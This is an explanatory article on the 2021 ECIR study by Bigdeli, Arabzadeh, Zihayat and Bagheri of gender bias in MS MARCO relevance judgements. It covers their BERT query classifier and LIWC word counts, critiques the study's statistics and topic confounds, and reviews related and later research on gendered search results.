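# Gender bias in relevance judgement datasets: the ECIR 2021 study by Bigdeli, Arabzadeh, Zihayat and Bagheri

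## What are relevance judgements, and why would gender bias in them matter?

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how to find the texts in a large collection that answer a query and rank the best ones first. Researchers in the field rely on relevance judgements, which are records that a person marked a document as relevant to a query. Many search systems now learn from these records and can reproduce patterns in them when returning results. In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (2021), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues examined whether the judgements in MS MARCO, a widely used Microsoft collection, carry gender stereotypes. They concluded that they do, because passages judged relevant to queries about women differed in emotional, cognitive and motivational wording from passages judged relevant to queries about men.

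### Queries, passages and judgements

A collection for search research consists of texts, queries, and the relevance judgements that connect them. One real query in the MS MARCO collection is "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada" (OSAP is Ontario's student aid programme). One of the collection's 8.8 million passages says that an applicant must be a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person. A human reader marked that passage as relevant to the query, and the recorded pair is a relevance judgement. Researchers often call it a "qrel".

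Researchers can use the entry to score or train a ranker, which is any system that orders documents for a query. To score one, they give it the OSAP query and check how high it places the marked passage. To train one, they show a neural network the query with the marked passage and an unmarked passage, and adjust the network until the marked passage scores higher. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of neural search methods, explains that older collections held too few judgements for serious training and that MS MARCO was the first public one large enough. MS MARCO's organisers supply ready-made training examples. They take the unmarked passages from keyword search results, and nobody has checked that those passages are irrelevant.

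The survey also stresses that every relevance judgement is an opinion. When two people judge the same documents for the same query, their choices are commonly reported to overlap by 60%. This disagreement does little harm when comparing systems, because if one system beats another under one person's judgements, it usually does so under another's. But this finding only covers the ways in which assessors differ. If they share a bias, replacing one assessor with another does not remove it.

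### How people judged MS MARCO

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) describes how the judgements were made. The team sampled questions from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For each question, Bing retrieved web pages, and software extracted about ten passages from them. Crowd-sourced workers (called "editors" in the paper) saw these passages in Bing's order, wrote an answer in their own words, and marked the passages they had used. The team did not ask them to mark every passage that contained the answer. The team originally built the dataset to test whether machines could read a text and answer questions about it, and only later reused the marks as relevance judgements for search.

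The resulting training set covers 502,939 queries but has only 532,761 judgements, an average of 1.06 per query. A more traditional test set from 2019, whose assessors judged pooled results from many systems, has only 43 queries but more than 200 judgements for each.

The one marked passage is often not the best one. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, ran a neural ranker on the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set, 94% of which have a single marked passage. For 5,112 queries, the ranker's top result was not a marked passage. Crowd workers who compared the two preferred the ranker's choice in 2,996 cases, or 59%. A judgement in MS MARCO therefore means that one editor, looking at a short list, found the passage good enough to write an answer from. Equally good passages may be unmarked.

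The wording of judged passages depends on what the web contains, what Bing shortlisted and what the editor picked. A gender pattern could enter at any of these points, so it need not come from the editors' own attitudes.

### Rankers and how researchers score them

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is the standard ranker that needs no judgements. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, gives rarer words more weight, and corrects for the document's length. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also titled *MS MARCO*, point out that BM25 has few settings to tune and works acceptably almost anywhere without training data. A neural ranker is a neural network that learns from relevance judgements how to order documents for a query. The best-known ones of this period are versions of BERT, a language model that has learned general patterns of English from a large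 body of text, trained further on MS MARCO. They can match a query to a passage that shares none of its words.

MS MARCO's official score is MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten. Each query scores 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if no relevant result is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. For example, if a ranker places the passage marked relevant first for one query, fourth for another and outside the top ten for a third, its MRR@10 is (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

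On this measure, BM25 scores about 0.17 on MS MARCO. In January 2019 the best competing system scored 0.281 on the test queries, and within a week the first ranker built on BERT reached 0.359, according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*. This jump led much of the field to work on neural rankers, and so to use MS MARCO's judgements.

MRR@10 gives no credit for a good passage that no editor marked. If a ranker puts a better, unmarked passage first and the marked one second, it gets 0.5 for that query instead of 1. A gender bias in the judgements would therefore do damage. For example, if several passages answer questions about nursing pay equally well, but the marked ones tend to call the nurse "she", a network trained on these marks can learn to treat "she" as a sign of relevance. Researchers who then test the network on judgements of the same kind will see its score go up and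 have no reason to suspect a bias.

The example is hypothetical, but the collection's organisers worried about the same mechanism for reasons unrelated to gender. Craswell and colleagues raised the possibility that neural rankers learn "quirks" of the sparse marking, which would raise their scores without helping people who search. To check, they scored rankers trained on MS MARCO against separate, much denser judgements by assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found that the large gains held up. So most of what the rankers learn is probably real relevance. They could still learn a modest lean in gendered wording as well, since it would hardly affect the results of a test of overall search quality.

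MS MARCO is still in use. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) uses it for training and calls it "widely used", though its researchers had a large language model add judgements because the human ones are sparse. Researchers disagree about whether such models can fully replace human assessors. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) cites studies in which the models' judgements match or exceed human accuracy, and researchers who hold that a reliable test collection still needs people as its final authority.

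### What researchers knew by 2020

Researchers found evidence of gender bias in search results before anyone looked for it in relevance judgements. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) took 1,765 MS MARCO queries that don't refer to a particular gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", ran them through BM25 and six neural rankers, and looked for gendered words in the top results. A query about a king should return passages about men, but a neutral query gives no reason to favour either gender, so they treated a lean in its results as bias.

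They report two measures side by side, Rank Bias and Average Rank Bias, or ARaB. Rank Bias is the simpler form, and ARaB builds on it. Both use a list of 32 male words ("he", "man", "him" and so on) and 32 female ones. If 4 of the top 10 passages contain a male word and 3 contain a female word, the simpler form gives that query a score of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A positive score means a lean toward men and a negative one a lean toward women, and the ranker's score is the average over all queries. (This is the "Boolean" version, which asks only whether a passage contains such a word. Another version uses the logarithm of how often the words occur.)

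ARaB also accounts for the order of the results. It repeats the subtraction for the first result alone, then for the first two, and so on up to all ten, and averages the ten values. Suppose only one of the ten passages has gendered words, and they are male. The simpler form gives 0.1 wherever the passage appears. ARaB gives 0.29 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes tenth. Giving more weight to early results makes sense if people mostly read the top of the page.

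All seven rankers showed a male bias. On Boolean ARaB at a cutoff of ten results, BM25 scored 0.031 and BERT-Base, the smaller of two BERT rankers, scored 0.057, the highest of the seven. BERT-Base was also far better at search, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.342 against 0.192 for BM25. Neural rankers had a higher bias score than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons, which covered different rankers, cutoffs and versions of the measure.

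These numbers are small, though. In the simpler form of the measure, BM25 scores 0.039 and BERT-Base 0.056, which means that among a thousand results, passages with male words outnumber those with female words by 39 and 56 respectively. The queries also don't represent ordinary searches, because Rekabsaz and Schedl chose them from those whose results leaned most strongly toward one gender. They acknowledge, too, that the measure doesn't adjust for the gender balance of the collection. If web text mentions men more often than women, any ranker will tend to score above zero, which may fully account for BM25's 0.031. The comparison between rankers is more reliable because they all searched the same passages.

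Earlier training may be one reason the neural rankers show more gender bias than BM25. Pre-trained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words' meanings, are known to place "nurse" close to "she". Rekabsaz and Schedl tested this explanation by training four of their rankers twice, once starting from such vectors and once from random numbers. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the pre-trained start gave a bias score that was higher or no different. But with the random start, all four rankers still scored above BM25 on Boolean ARaB at ten results, and one of them, KNRM, scored 0.040, slightly higher than with the pre-trained vectors. The randomly started rankers had learned what they knew about words from MS MARCO, which suggests that its relevance judgements may be a source of the bias, although the design of the networks could also produce it.

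Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, took a different approach on Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 queries. They used word vectors to score how stereotypically male or female a text's language is, then measured how closely the results' scores follow the query's. Their baseline was a hypothetical perfect search engine that returns exactly the documents human assessors judged relevant. Rankers that compare texts by averaging their word vectors went well above this baseline, by up to 84%, while BM25 exceeded it by 11% and two neural rankers by 6% and 28%.

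### The question about the judgements themselves

Both of these studies measured rankers. Bigdeli and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explored potential biases in the relevance judgements. They considered this a serious omission because researchers use the judgements both to train rankers and to evaluate them. They argued that a bias in the judgements would directly affect how search systems operate. They gave this as a reason for the study and did not train a ranker to test it.

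The claim to be first needs a small qualification, because Fabris and colleagues had already measured gendered language in judged documents. The language of documents that people had judged relevant followed the gender of the query with a slope of 0.085, while randomly chosen documents gave a slope near zero. Fabris and colleagues attributed this to a mixture of historical bias in the news and the vocabulary that a topic requires, since an article on in vitro fertilisation can hardly avoid the language of gynaecology. They used the figure as a baseline for rankers and did not pursue it further. Bigdeli and colleagues studied the bias in judged documents itself, on a much larger collection, and used measures of psychological wording instead of a single gender score.

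Amin Bigdeli, Negar Arabzadeh, Morteza Zihayat and Ebrahim Bagheri were all at Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University) and presented the paper at the European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR). Arabzadeh was also lead author on the study that found people often prefer a ranker's top result to the marked passage. Bagheri and Zihayat supervised Bigdeli's master's thesis, *Exploration and Mitigation of Stereotypical Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Systems* (2022). The thesis extends the work from finding bias in the judgements to reducing it, both in the judgements and in the rankers that learn from them.

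## How did the study label queries by gender and measure the documents?

MS MARCO does not record whether a query is about women or men, so Bigdeli and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories, and used it to label more than 50,000 queries as female, male or neutral. They then compared the passages that people had judged relevant to each group by counting certain kinds of words in them. The labels describe the words of a query, not the person who typed it.

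### The labelled examples

The examples came from Rekabsaz and Schedl, who had collected them while looking for neutral queries to test rankers on. For each of their seven rankers, they made one list of the queries whose top ten results leaned most toward men and another of those whose top ten leaned most toward women. The top 500 queries from each of the 14 lists together contained 3,924 different queries.

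Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sorted each query into one of four categories, and the majority decided. Rekabsaz and Schedl removed the 174 queries on which all three disagreed. A query counted as female or male if any word or phrase in it referred to that gender. The reference could be explicit, as in "who was the king of ancient rome" (male), implied, as in "earliest pregnancy symptoms" (female), or a person's name, as in "who was oprah winfrey" (female). "What is a synonym for beautiful" is neutral, although its search results leaned strongly enough toward one gender to put it in the pool.

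The workers' votes produced 742 female, 1,202 male and 1,765 neutral queries, plus 41 in a category for other or multiple genders. Bigdeli and colleagues dropped the 41 because they were too few to train a classifier on, which left 3,709 queries.

### The classifier

Bigdeli and colleagues compared eight classifiers by 5-fold cross-validation. They split the examples into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Accuracy is the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly. F1 combines precision and recall for a single category. For the female category, precision is the share of queries labelled female that are female, and recall is the share of female queries that the classifier finds. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

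| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 neutral | F1 male | F1 female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.816 |
| DistilBERT (uncased) | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.815 |
| RoBERTa | 0.810 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.733 |
| DistilBERT (cased) | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.730 |
| BERT (cased) | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.710 |
| XLNet (cased) | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.805 | 0.710 |
| Word2Vec | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
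| fastText | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.615 |

For comparison, a program that answered "neutral" every time would have an accuracy of 0.476.

Word2Vec and fastText give each word one fixed vector, so "virginia" has the same vector in "virginia woolf" and "virginia beach". The other six are language models like BERT, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it. This should help with names, and all six did better. The uncased models ignore capital letters, and they may have done better than the cased ones because people often type names in lower case when they search. All eight classifiers did worst on female queries, probably because they had the fewest training examples for them.

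### Labelling the MS MARCO queries

Bigdeli and colleagues used the uncased BERT classifier to label 51,827 queries from MS MARCO's full development set, rather than the 6,980-query portion that researchers usually test on. Each query had at least one passage judged relevant, and none had been used to train the classifier. It labelled 48,200 queries neutral, 2,222 male and 1,405 female. To make the groups equal, the team kept all 1,405 female queries and drew 1,405 at random from each of the other two groups. With just over one relevance judgement per query, each group has roughly 1,500 passages.

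The accuracy of 0.856 does not apply to these labels, because gendered queries make up 52% of the training examples but only 7% of the labels in the development set. When neutral queries are this common, even a low error rate among them produces many false gendered labels. If the classifier wrongly labelled 2% of about 48,000 neutral queries as female or male, those 960 queries would be about a quarter of the 3,627 it labelled as gendered. At an error rate of 1% the share would be 13%, and at 4% more than half.

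The true rate at which the classifier mislabelled neutral queries is unknown, but it must be well below the rate in cross-validation. An F1 of 0.862 for neutral queries suggests that the classifier got roughly one in seven of them wrong. At that rate, it would have produced more than 6,500 false gendered labels on the development set, but it gave only 3,627 gendered labels in all. The training examples were probably harder to classify than ordinary queries, since Rekabsaz and Schedl had picked them for their gendered search results. A typical neutral query, such as the one about Ontario's student aid, is easy to classify.

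The classifier's errors matter much less when it labels gendered queries as neutral, because 500 such queries would make up only about 1% of the neutral group.

The effect of false gendered labels depends on which queries receive them. Random errors would mix neutral queries into the female and male groups, so the study would understate any difference between the two. Errors that follow stereotypes would be worse, because the study would partly be measuring the classifier's stereotypes. BERT, like pre-trained word vectors, may associate nurses with women. If the classifier labelled "how much do nurses earn" as female, passages about nursing would count as passages about women.

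A hand check of the labels could settle this, but Bigdeli and colleagues do not report one. The four of them later wrote a book with three other researchers, *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025), which surveys the field's work on gender bias. In an overview of five sets of queries for studying such bias, they mark this one as the only set without a human annotator. Someone could quickly read 200 of the 1,405 female queries, chosen at random, and estimate the share of wrong labels to within about six or seven percentage points. Other researchers could do this because Bigdeli and colleagues released their data and code.

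### Two genders only

The three labels do not cover people who are neither men nor women. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledged that treating gender as binary neglects its broader meaning, but considered it necessary for practical reasons. Their fourth category, which Bigdeli and colleagues dropped, combined queries about transgender or bigender people with queries that mention more than one gender, such as "how long was shakespeare married to ann". Without that category, the classifier must label a query like this female, male or neutral, even though a passage that answers it will probably mention both a man and a woman.

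In their book, Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept the objection. They write that a binary view ignores non-binary and transgender people, and they call for datasets that reflect a wider range of identities. They are particularly concerned that the omission could leave some people with worse information when they search about health. They also warn that results from small annotated datasets may not generalise, a reasonable worry about a classifier trained on 3,709 examples.

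The objection means that the study cannot show how judged passages describe transgender or non-binary people, but it does not invalidate the comparison between passages about women and passages about men.

### Counting words with LIWC

Bigdeli and colleagues measured the passages with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists developed to study how people express thoughts and feelings. Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015) explain how it works in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*. Its dictionary has almost 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons, each assigned to one or more categories. The stem "hungr", for example, covers "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". The program looks up each word in a text and adds one to the count for every category the word belongs to. "Cried" counts as sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, a verb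 and a reference to the past. The program then divides each count by the number of words in the text and reports the result as a percentage.

Here is an invented passage of 25 words, in which each word is worth 4%:

"Nausea is common by week six. When a mom is worried, her clinic should know, because a pill can affect the baby."

| Category | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Female references | mom, her | 8% |
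| Male references | none | 0% |
| Anxiety | worried | 4% |
| Insight | know | 4% |
| Causation | because, effect | 8% |
| Discrepancy | should | 4% |

"Worried" also adds 4% to negative emotion, because LIWC places anxiety, anger and sadness inside that broader category.

An anxiety score of 4% is very high. In the 231 million words of text that Pennebaker and colleagues collected, from novels to tweets, anxiety words make up 0.31% of words on average and anger words 0.54%. At 0.31%, about one 50-word passage in seven would contain an anxiety word. A single passage's score therefore means little, and even the average for a group of 1,500 may depend on about 200 passages.

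LIWC also counts words regardless of context, so "There is no reason to be worried" scores for anxiety just as "she is worried" does. "Kill" belongs to both the anger and death categories, so a passage about an antibiotic that kills bacteria scores for anger.

Pennebaker and colleagues support their categories with an experiment in which 72 first-year students wrote either about their feelings on starting college or, unemotionally, about an object or event. LIWC's scores agreed with the ratings of four human judges. But those students were describing their own experiences, whereas MS MARCO's passages mostly explain a topic, so the word "worried" in one of them may have nothing to do with the feelings of its writer or of the women it mentions.

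Bigdeli and colleagues reported 22 LIWC categories in four groups: emotions, cognitive processes, drives (such as achievement and power) and personal concerns (such as work and money). They call one of the drives "risk avoidance", but its name in LIWC is "risk". Its sample words are "danger" and "doubt", so a passage can score high because it discusses dangers, even if no one in it avoids them.

Bigdeli and colleagues cite the wrong version of the LIWC software. Their reference, Pennebaker, Francis and Booth's *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (2001), is the manual for a version with no categories for female references, male references, affiliation, power, reward, risk or differentiation. The 2015 version has all of these, and its manual lists them as new or substantially revised. The study therefore almost certainly used LIWC2015, and a researcher who wants to repeat it should use that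 version too.

### Gender words as a check on the labels

Bigdeli and colleagues used LIWC to count female and male references in the passages, which they did not label by gender, and compared the counts with the queries' gender labels. Passages judged relevant to female queries had mostly female references, those for male queries had mostly male ones, and those for neutral queries had no clear majority of either. The researchers took this as evidence that the classifier worked and that LIWC suited this kind of text.

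The result shows that the labels are broadly right, because a classifier that guessed at random would not produce this pattern. But it does not rule out a substantial share of errors. Suppose female references make up 6% of the words in passages for truly female queries and 1% in passages for neutral ones. If a quarter of the queries labelled female were really neutral, the group would still average 4.75% and look clearly female.

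The check is also weaker evidence for LIWC's other categories. Female and male references are mostly plain words such as "her" and "dad", and words within each category tend to occur in the same texts. In the 2015 manual, both categories score 0.87 out of a maximum of 1 for this consistency, while anger scores 0.53. Some of that gap is normal, since writers rarely repeat a point in other words. Still, LIWC can be good at counting "she" and "he" but much worse at detecting anger in an encyclopaedia-style passage.

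### What the charts measure

Bigdeli and colleagues' bar charts have scales that run to 50% or more, even for anxiety and anger. These cannot be LIWC's usual percentages of words, because no ordinary group of texts contains close to 30% anxiety words. The captions describe each bar as the percentage of a characteristic "across" the female, male and neutral query sets. The researchers most likely added up the three groups' scores and showed each group's share of the total.

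If so, the charts make small differences look large. Suppose anxiety words make up 0.4% of the text in the female group and 0.3% in each of the other two. The bars would be 40%, 30% and 30%, and the ten-point gap would represent one extra anxiety word per thousand words.

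## What did the study find, and do the differences show bias?

Bigdeli and colleagues found that passages judged relevant to female queries used more words for anxiety, sadness and thinking, while those for male queries used more words for anger, achievement, power, work and leisure. They concluded that stereotypical biases are prevalent in relevance judgements. The differences may well be real, but they are weak evidence of bias because the two groups of passages answer different questions. A passage about breast screening and one about a basketball player's titles would differ in wording even if the people who judged them had no prejudices.

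### The findings

The gender references in the passages matched the queries, with no overall lean toward women or men. The bias that Bigdeli and colleagues reported is in the other LIWC categories, which they compared with psychological research on how women and men differ.

| LIWC category | Higher in passages for | What the research they cite found in people |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | neither | none cited |
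| Anxiety | female queries | higher in women, in a study of Chinese students |
| Sadness | female queries | no significant difference in average depression, in the same study |
| Anger | male queries | no systematic difference |
| Cognitive processes | female queries | similar abilities on most functions |
| Affiliation | male queries | higher in women |
| Achievement, power | male queries | higher in men |
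| Reward | female queries | none cited |
| Risk | female queries | men take greater risks |
| Personal concerns, such as work and leisure | male queries | a difference in leisure time, but none in religiosity |

Negative emotion as a whole was also higher in passages for female queries.

Bigdeli and colleagues mostly treated a difference as a stereotype when the research did not support it. They therefore considered the results for anger and cognitive processes biased. They did not consider the differences in drives (affiliation to risk in the table) stereotypical, because researchers had observed them in people. This explanation does not fit affiliation, since the research they cite found more of it in women.

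### How large are the gaps?

The paper's charts do not show this, because they appear to give each group's share of a total rather than how often the words occur. Bigdeli and colleagues also report no significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

By a rough calculation, 1,500 passages of 50 words would contain about 230 anxiety words at the average rate of 0.31%. Two such groups with no real difference between them would still differ by more than 40 words, or about six points on the chart, about one time in twenty. For insight words, which are seven times as common, the margin is about two points. The true margins are wider, because a passage that mentions worry once is likely to mention it again. And with 22 categories, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

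Chance probably does not explain all of the differences. The scale for personal concerns runs to 70%, which suggests that at least one gap in that category is well beyond these margins.

### Words in a passage and traits of people

Bigdeli and colleagues interpreted the higher rate of cognitive-process words in passages for female queries as "superior degrees of cognitive capacity". They concluded that the judgements contain an implicit bias, since women and men have similar cognitive abilities. But the category's sample words are "cause", "know" and "ought", and a writer explaining what causes morning sickness will use such words regardless of anyone's cognitive abilities. Even if the words did measure ability, the passages would portray women as the more capable sex, which is the opposite of the usual stereotype.

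The rate of cognitive-process words also depends heavily on the kind of text. Pennebaker and colleagues found that these words make up 12.5% of personal writing about emotional topics but only 7.5% of *New York Times* articles. This difference is not evidence that the newspaper's journalists are less intelligent.

Wikipedia biographies give the opposite result. *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) used an earlier version of LIWC's dictionary to compare the opening summaries of women's and men's biographies. Only 2 of 20 categories differed significantly: sexual words were more common for women, and cognitive-process words for men. The researchers saw the difference in cognitive words as a possible sign of objectification, in which writers neglect women's thoughts and experiences. So one team saw bias in a higher rate of cognitive words for women, and another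 saw possible bias in a lower rate. The teams counted differently and analysed different kinds of text, so both results may be correct. But if a gap in either direction can count as bias, researchers need an independent way to decide what the rate should be.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues also removed false matches by hand. The dictionary's stem for "virgin" matched the place name Virginia, and its stem for "lynch" put the name Lynch in the death category. Bigdeli and colleagues don't report removing false matches, although many gendered queries are about named people.

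Instead of counting words, researchers can have people read the passages. For *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), researchers asked 180 crowd workers to label documents as biased toward women, biased toward men or neutral, and used the majority label. Unlike LIWC, readers can tell whether "worried" reflects a stereotype or describes a patient waiting for a test result.

### Should judged passages differ at all?

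Bigdeli and colleagues argue that judged passages should show no significant differences in psychological wording between female and male queries, whether those differences come from stereotypes or physiology. Rekabsaz and Schedl, by contrast, had written a year earlier that they expected results for a gendered query to lean toward that gender, and they did not regard this as societal bias.

These positions are compatible up to a point. Rekabsaz and Schedl were writing about gendered words such as "she", and one can accept that answers about queens mention women and still object if they also dwell on anxiety. But the same reasoning applies to any word needed to answer the question. *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2022) gives "what is mammogram screening?" as an example of a female query and "how many rings does michael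 jordan has?" as a male one. A good answer about mammograms is likely to mention risk, and one about Jordan's championship rings is likely to mention winning, so an editor could make the two alike only by choosing worse answers.

One practical argument for the stricter standard is that a neural ranker learns patterns in its training data whatever their cause. If passages for female queries contain more anxious language, the ranker might learn to favour such language for female queries in general, even where a calmer passage answers equally well. How likely this is depends on the training examples. MS MARCO's ready-made examples pair a passage marked as relevant with an unmarked one for the same query. If all the passages about mammograms mention risk equally often, those mentions don't help to separate the marked passage from the others, so training would do little to make the ranker favour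 them. The most damaging bias would therefore be a difference between marked and unmarked passages for the same query, which Bigdeli and colleagues did not measure.

### The effect of topic

The 2022 paper lists five examples of each kind of query, all from the set that crowd workers labelled. The five male queries all name a man, and one of them asks about net worth. Three of the female queries name a woman or a female character, and the other two are about pregnancy and mammograms. Ten examples are too few to show what thousands of queries are like, but if the full groups differ in a similar way, many of the study's findings would follow from that difference. Health advice often mentions risks and causes, and passages about famous men would often mention careers, money and success. Sport alone could raise several scores at once, because "team" counts as both a work word and an achievement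 word in the dictionary that Graells-Garrido and colleagues used.

The same problem arises in studies of Wikipedia, and Field, Park and colleagues (2021) found a way to reduce it. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, they paired each biography of a woman with one of a man who had similar category labels, such as nationality and occupation, and gave rare labels more weight. Before matching, the words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club". After matching, words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced them.

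Controlling for topic can reverse an apparent bias rather than remove it. Field and colleagues found that biographies of Asian Americans were longer than the comparison articles before matching (738 words against 711) but shorter than matched articles (792 against 854). The raw differences in MS MARCO could likewise exaggerate a bias, hide one or point in the wrong direction.

A similar method for search would pair "how old is tom selleck?" with a question about an actress's age. It would have to leave out queries about pregnancy, which has no close male counterpart.

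### Judges, texts and searchers

Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe in their book two ways gender bias can enter a judged collection. Judges may bring their own stereotypes, or the texts they choose from may already be biased. For example, Rekabsaz and Schedl note that documents that mention nurses tend to mention women too, so even a simple keyword search for "nurse" returns far more about women than men. Seyedsalehi and colleagues present the 2021 study as evidence of bias in content, which is fair because the study could not isolate the judges' contribution.

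The differences could also come from the people who search. If Bing's users ask about women's health more often than men's, passages for female queries will contain more words about risk and worry. This could happen even if each passage were a fair answer and each judge were impartial.

Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, tested the judges directly. They used six neutral queries on stereotyped topics, such as "how to become ceo" and "how to easily clean at home". For each query they had one relevant and one non-relevant passage, each in a female and a male version meant to differ only in gendered words. One title, for example, is "What enables some women to become CEOs?", with "men" in the male version. The passages come from the *Grep-BiasIR* dataset (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2023).

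Fifty crowd workers in the United States rated the passages from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The table gives their average ratings. The p-value is the probability of a gap between averages at least as large as the one observed if the gendered wording made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Topic (expected stereotype) | Relevant, female | Relevant, male | p | Non-relevant, female | Non-relevant, male | p |
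|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (female) | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.621 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.048 |
| Career (male) | 1.62 | 1.74 | 0.690 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| Child care (female) | 1.74 | 1.64 | 0.740 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.330 |
| Cognitive capability (male) | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.346 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.346 |
| Domestic work (female) | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.053 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.141 |
| Physical capability (male) | 1.38 | 1.48 | 0.628 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 0.079 |

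Among the relevant passages, the version that fitted the stereotype scored higher for five of the six queries, but no gap was significant. The largest gap, for domestic work, may have more to do with vocabulary than with stereotypes, because the female version mentions a "housewife" and the male version a "houseman", a much rarer word.

The only significant result went against the expected stereotype. For the query "what is considered plus size", raters scored a non-relevant passage about being underweight higher when it was about men. This may be luck, since twelve independent comparisons have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result even if gendered wording has no effect. But the male version of the non-relevant passage scored higher for all six queries. A mild general preference for male wording would fit that pattern better than stereotypes about particular topics.

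In a smaller experiment, Krieg and colleagues had 10 women and 10 men rate the passages for two of the queries. They found no significant effect of the rater's gender, but with so few raters they could only have detected a very large effect.

Krieg and colleagues write in their conclusion that biased content influences people's relevance judgements, especially on female topics, but their results do not support a claim that strong. In their discussion, they say that they cannot draw reliable conclusions and see only a possible tendency.

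The experiment does not rule out a small bias either. With 50 ratings per version and a typical spread of 0.8 points, it would miss a true gap of 0.2 points about three times in four. A preference of that size could matter in MS MARCO, where editors chose from about ten passages and must sometimes have found two equally good.

Krieg and colleagues varied the gendered words in answers to neutral queries, which is not the kind of wording that Bigdeli and colleagues measured. To test for the bias reported in 2021, researchers would have to show people a query about women with two equally good answers, one more anxious in tone than the other, and then do the same with a query about men.

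### The missing comparison

MS MARCO already contains the data for a better test. For each query, Bajaj and colleagues released the ten or so passages that the editor saw and labelled any that the editor used. Researchers could compare each passage used with the others shown for the same query. This would remove most of the effect of topic, because Bing retrieved them all for the same question.

Suppose anxiety words make up 0.4% of the chosen passages for female queries and 0.3% for male queries. If the passed-over passages have the same two rates, the gap comes from the queries or the texts that Bing found, not from the editors' choices. If the passed-over passages have a rate of 0.3% for both groups, the editors favoured passages with anxiety words when the query was about women but not when it was about men, which would be good evidence of bias in the judging.

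Researchers making this comparison would have to adjust for position, because editors saw the passages in Bing's order and may have stopped at the first good answer. Some of the passages the editors did not choose do not answer the question, and their wording may differ for that reason. This should affect female and male queries about equally, unless Bing's results were worse for one group.

Even a careful version of this comparison would not detect bias in Bing's choice of the ten passages or in the text available on the web. To look for those biases, researchers would need to compare queries matched by topic, as Field and colleagues did with biographies. Bigdeli and colleagues made neither comparison.

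## How has later research used the result?

The study's researchers have made the most use of it. With new colleagues, they used its query classifier to compare how well rankers serve female and male queries, and then tried to reduce the differences in wording by adding training data. Both had some success, but the second relies on bias measures that often give conflicting results. Two recent papers from other groups cite the study only as background, and both overstate its findings.

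### Worse results for female queries

In their 2022 paper, Seyedsalehi and colleagues studied the quality of search results rather than their wording. They used the classifier to pick out 1,405 female and 1,405 male MS MARCO queries, and compared the MRR@10 of three rankers on each group. One ranker is BM25. The other two use Sentence-BERT, which turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the query's. One of these two starts from the language model MiniLM and the other from BERT-tiny.

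| Ranker | Male queries | Female queries | Male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.4913 | 0.4292 | 14% |
| BERT-tiny | 0.4065 | 0.3397 | 20% |
| BM25 | 0.2783 | 0.2284 | 22% |

With this many queries, chance alone would produce gaps this large less than one time in a thousand. Female queries are not especially hard, though, because BM25 seems to do better on both gendered groups than on MS MARCO as a whole, where it scores about 0.17.

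Seyedsalehi and colleagues attribute the gap to word overlap between queries and their judged passages. They argue that a network already trained on English text learns to connect a query with a passage more easily when both contain the same words. To check this, they calculated the BM25 score of each gendered query with its judged passage and found that male queries tended to score higher.

BM25 complicates this explanation because it has the largest relative gap of the three without any training on judgements. The explanation is also nearly circular for BM25, since a passage with a higher BM25 score will usually rank higher in BM25's results.

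The queries may be the reason. If male queries name a person more often, they will share more words with their passages, since a passage about Jon Jones's height will almost always include his name. BM25 also gives names more weight because they are rare. By contrast, a good passage for "effects of being pregnant" might use "pregnancy" and "expectant mothers" rather than the words in the query.

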